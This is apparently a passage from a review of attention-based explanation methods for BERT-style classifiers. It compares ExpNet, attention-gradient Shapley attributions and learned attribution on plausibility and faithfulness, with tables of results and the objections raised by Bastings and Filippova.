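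These gains are hard to interpret because the method tries to keep the original top tokens. If it succeeds, the improvement cannot come mainly from choosing better tokens, and any mistakes in the original ranking remain. The stability condition also does not guarantee faithfulness, since a network with the same evidence at every position would satisfy it perfectly.

Tutek and Šnajder, by contrast, wanted predictions to change when the weights do. The two aims can be compatible, because Hu and colleagues considered small changes to the weights, while Tutek and Šnajder shuffled or equalized them. If the weights are a good explanation, replacing "film" with "movie" should make little difference, but moving the weight from "horrible" to "just" should change the prediction.

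### Training a separate explainer

Other recent work leaves the model unchanged and uses a second method to compute an explanation from its attention weights. So far this work has used self-attention in transformers, which produces many weights per token.

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) describes each token by 24 numbers from the last layer of BERT. Twelve are the attention weights from the classification marker to the token, one per head, and twelve are the weights from the token to the marker. A small network called ExpNet converts these numbers into a probability that a person would mark the token as important. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. People marked all the test texts, but a language model marked the training texts for two of the tasks.

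| Agreement with people (F1) | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Best of the established methods | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ExpNet | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

ExpNet matched people's judgments more closely than any established method did. On grammar, however, all of those methods did worse than random choice, and ExpNet beat it by about the margin of error.

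More importantly, Mihaila measured only plausibility, arguing that removing words creates unnatural texts and that agreement with people is a sounder standard when the stakes are high. But an explainer that has learned what people mark could highlight "terrible" in a review even if BERT had relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this kind of explanation the most dangerous.

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) combined attention with Shapley values, the rule from game theory behind SHAP. They multiplied each self-attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero and averaged the products over all layers and heads. They measured faithfulness by masking tokens in BERT's input, and did not test the explanations on people.

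| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | Sufficiency, SST-2 | Comprehensiveness, IMDB | Sufficiency, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 |
| Weights from the classification marker | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 |
| The same weights × gradients | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 |

The weights alone beat random values, and multiplying them by gradients brought them close to SHAP with much less computation. The game theory contributed little to this result because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, the Shapley values for the version in the table are just these products rescaled. Their more elaborate versions, which count attention between all pairs of tokens, generally did worse.

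Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also trained an explainer on the weights of separate heads, but taught it with erasure instead of human judgment. They removed earlier tokens from a language model's input, measured the effect on the text it generated, and trained the explainer to predict that effect from each head's weights. The explainer was about as accurate as approaches that need many removals for every new text, and it took much less computation. They also used it to cut less important passages from the material a model consults to answer questions, which improved the answers.

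ExpNet and this method start from similar data and differ mainly in what they learn to predict. Only this method aims at faithfulness. Neither transfers easily to a pooling layer with a single head, because each token has only one weight and there is nothing to combine it with. An attention probe with eight heads would be more promising.

### Why use the weights at all?

Bastings and Filippova's objection that developers already have methods built to rank input words applies to these repairs too. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge weights by comparing them with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as a standard could use the gradients as the explanation.

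Using the weights as explanations saves a lot of computation compared with leave-one-out, but little compared with gradient methods. The network computes the weights anyway, whereas leave-one-out needs 201 runs for a review of 200 tokens and a gradient needs only one backward pass. The most successful remedies need that backward pass too. Chrysostomou and Aletras, and Eggen and colleagues, got their best attention-based results by multiplying the weights by gradients. Additive pooling and linear classifiers avoid the backward pass because the contributions are already part of their computation.

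Another reply is that the alternatives also have faults, as Bastings and Filippova admit. Erasing words can leave unnatural text, some gradient-based methods give unreliable results, and no list of scores for single words can fully explain how a deep network combined them. The methods also often disagree. These are good reasons to test any explanation, but they don't make the weights more faithful. The unnatural text also weakens the evidence for remedies that researchers tested by deleting or masking words.

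Bastings and Filippova mention networks that avoid part of the problem by first selecting a few words and then classifying the text from those words alone, so the rest of the text cannot reach the classifier directly. Which words the network selects can still carry hidden information about the label, as in the experiments of Bai and colleagues.

The objection also depends on the goal. Bastings and Filippova accept that it is worth studying what attention does inside a network, and that weights may suit other users. They cite Strout and colleagues, who found that people completed a task faster with attention trained on human annotations than with ordinary attention. For that purpose, weights should be judged by whether people work faster without making more mistakes.
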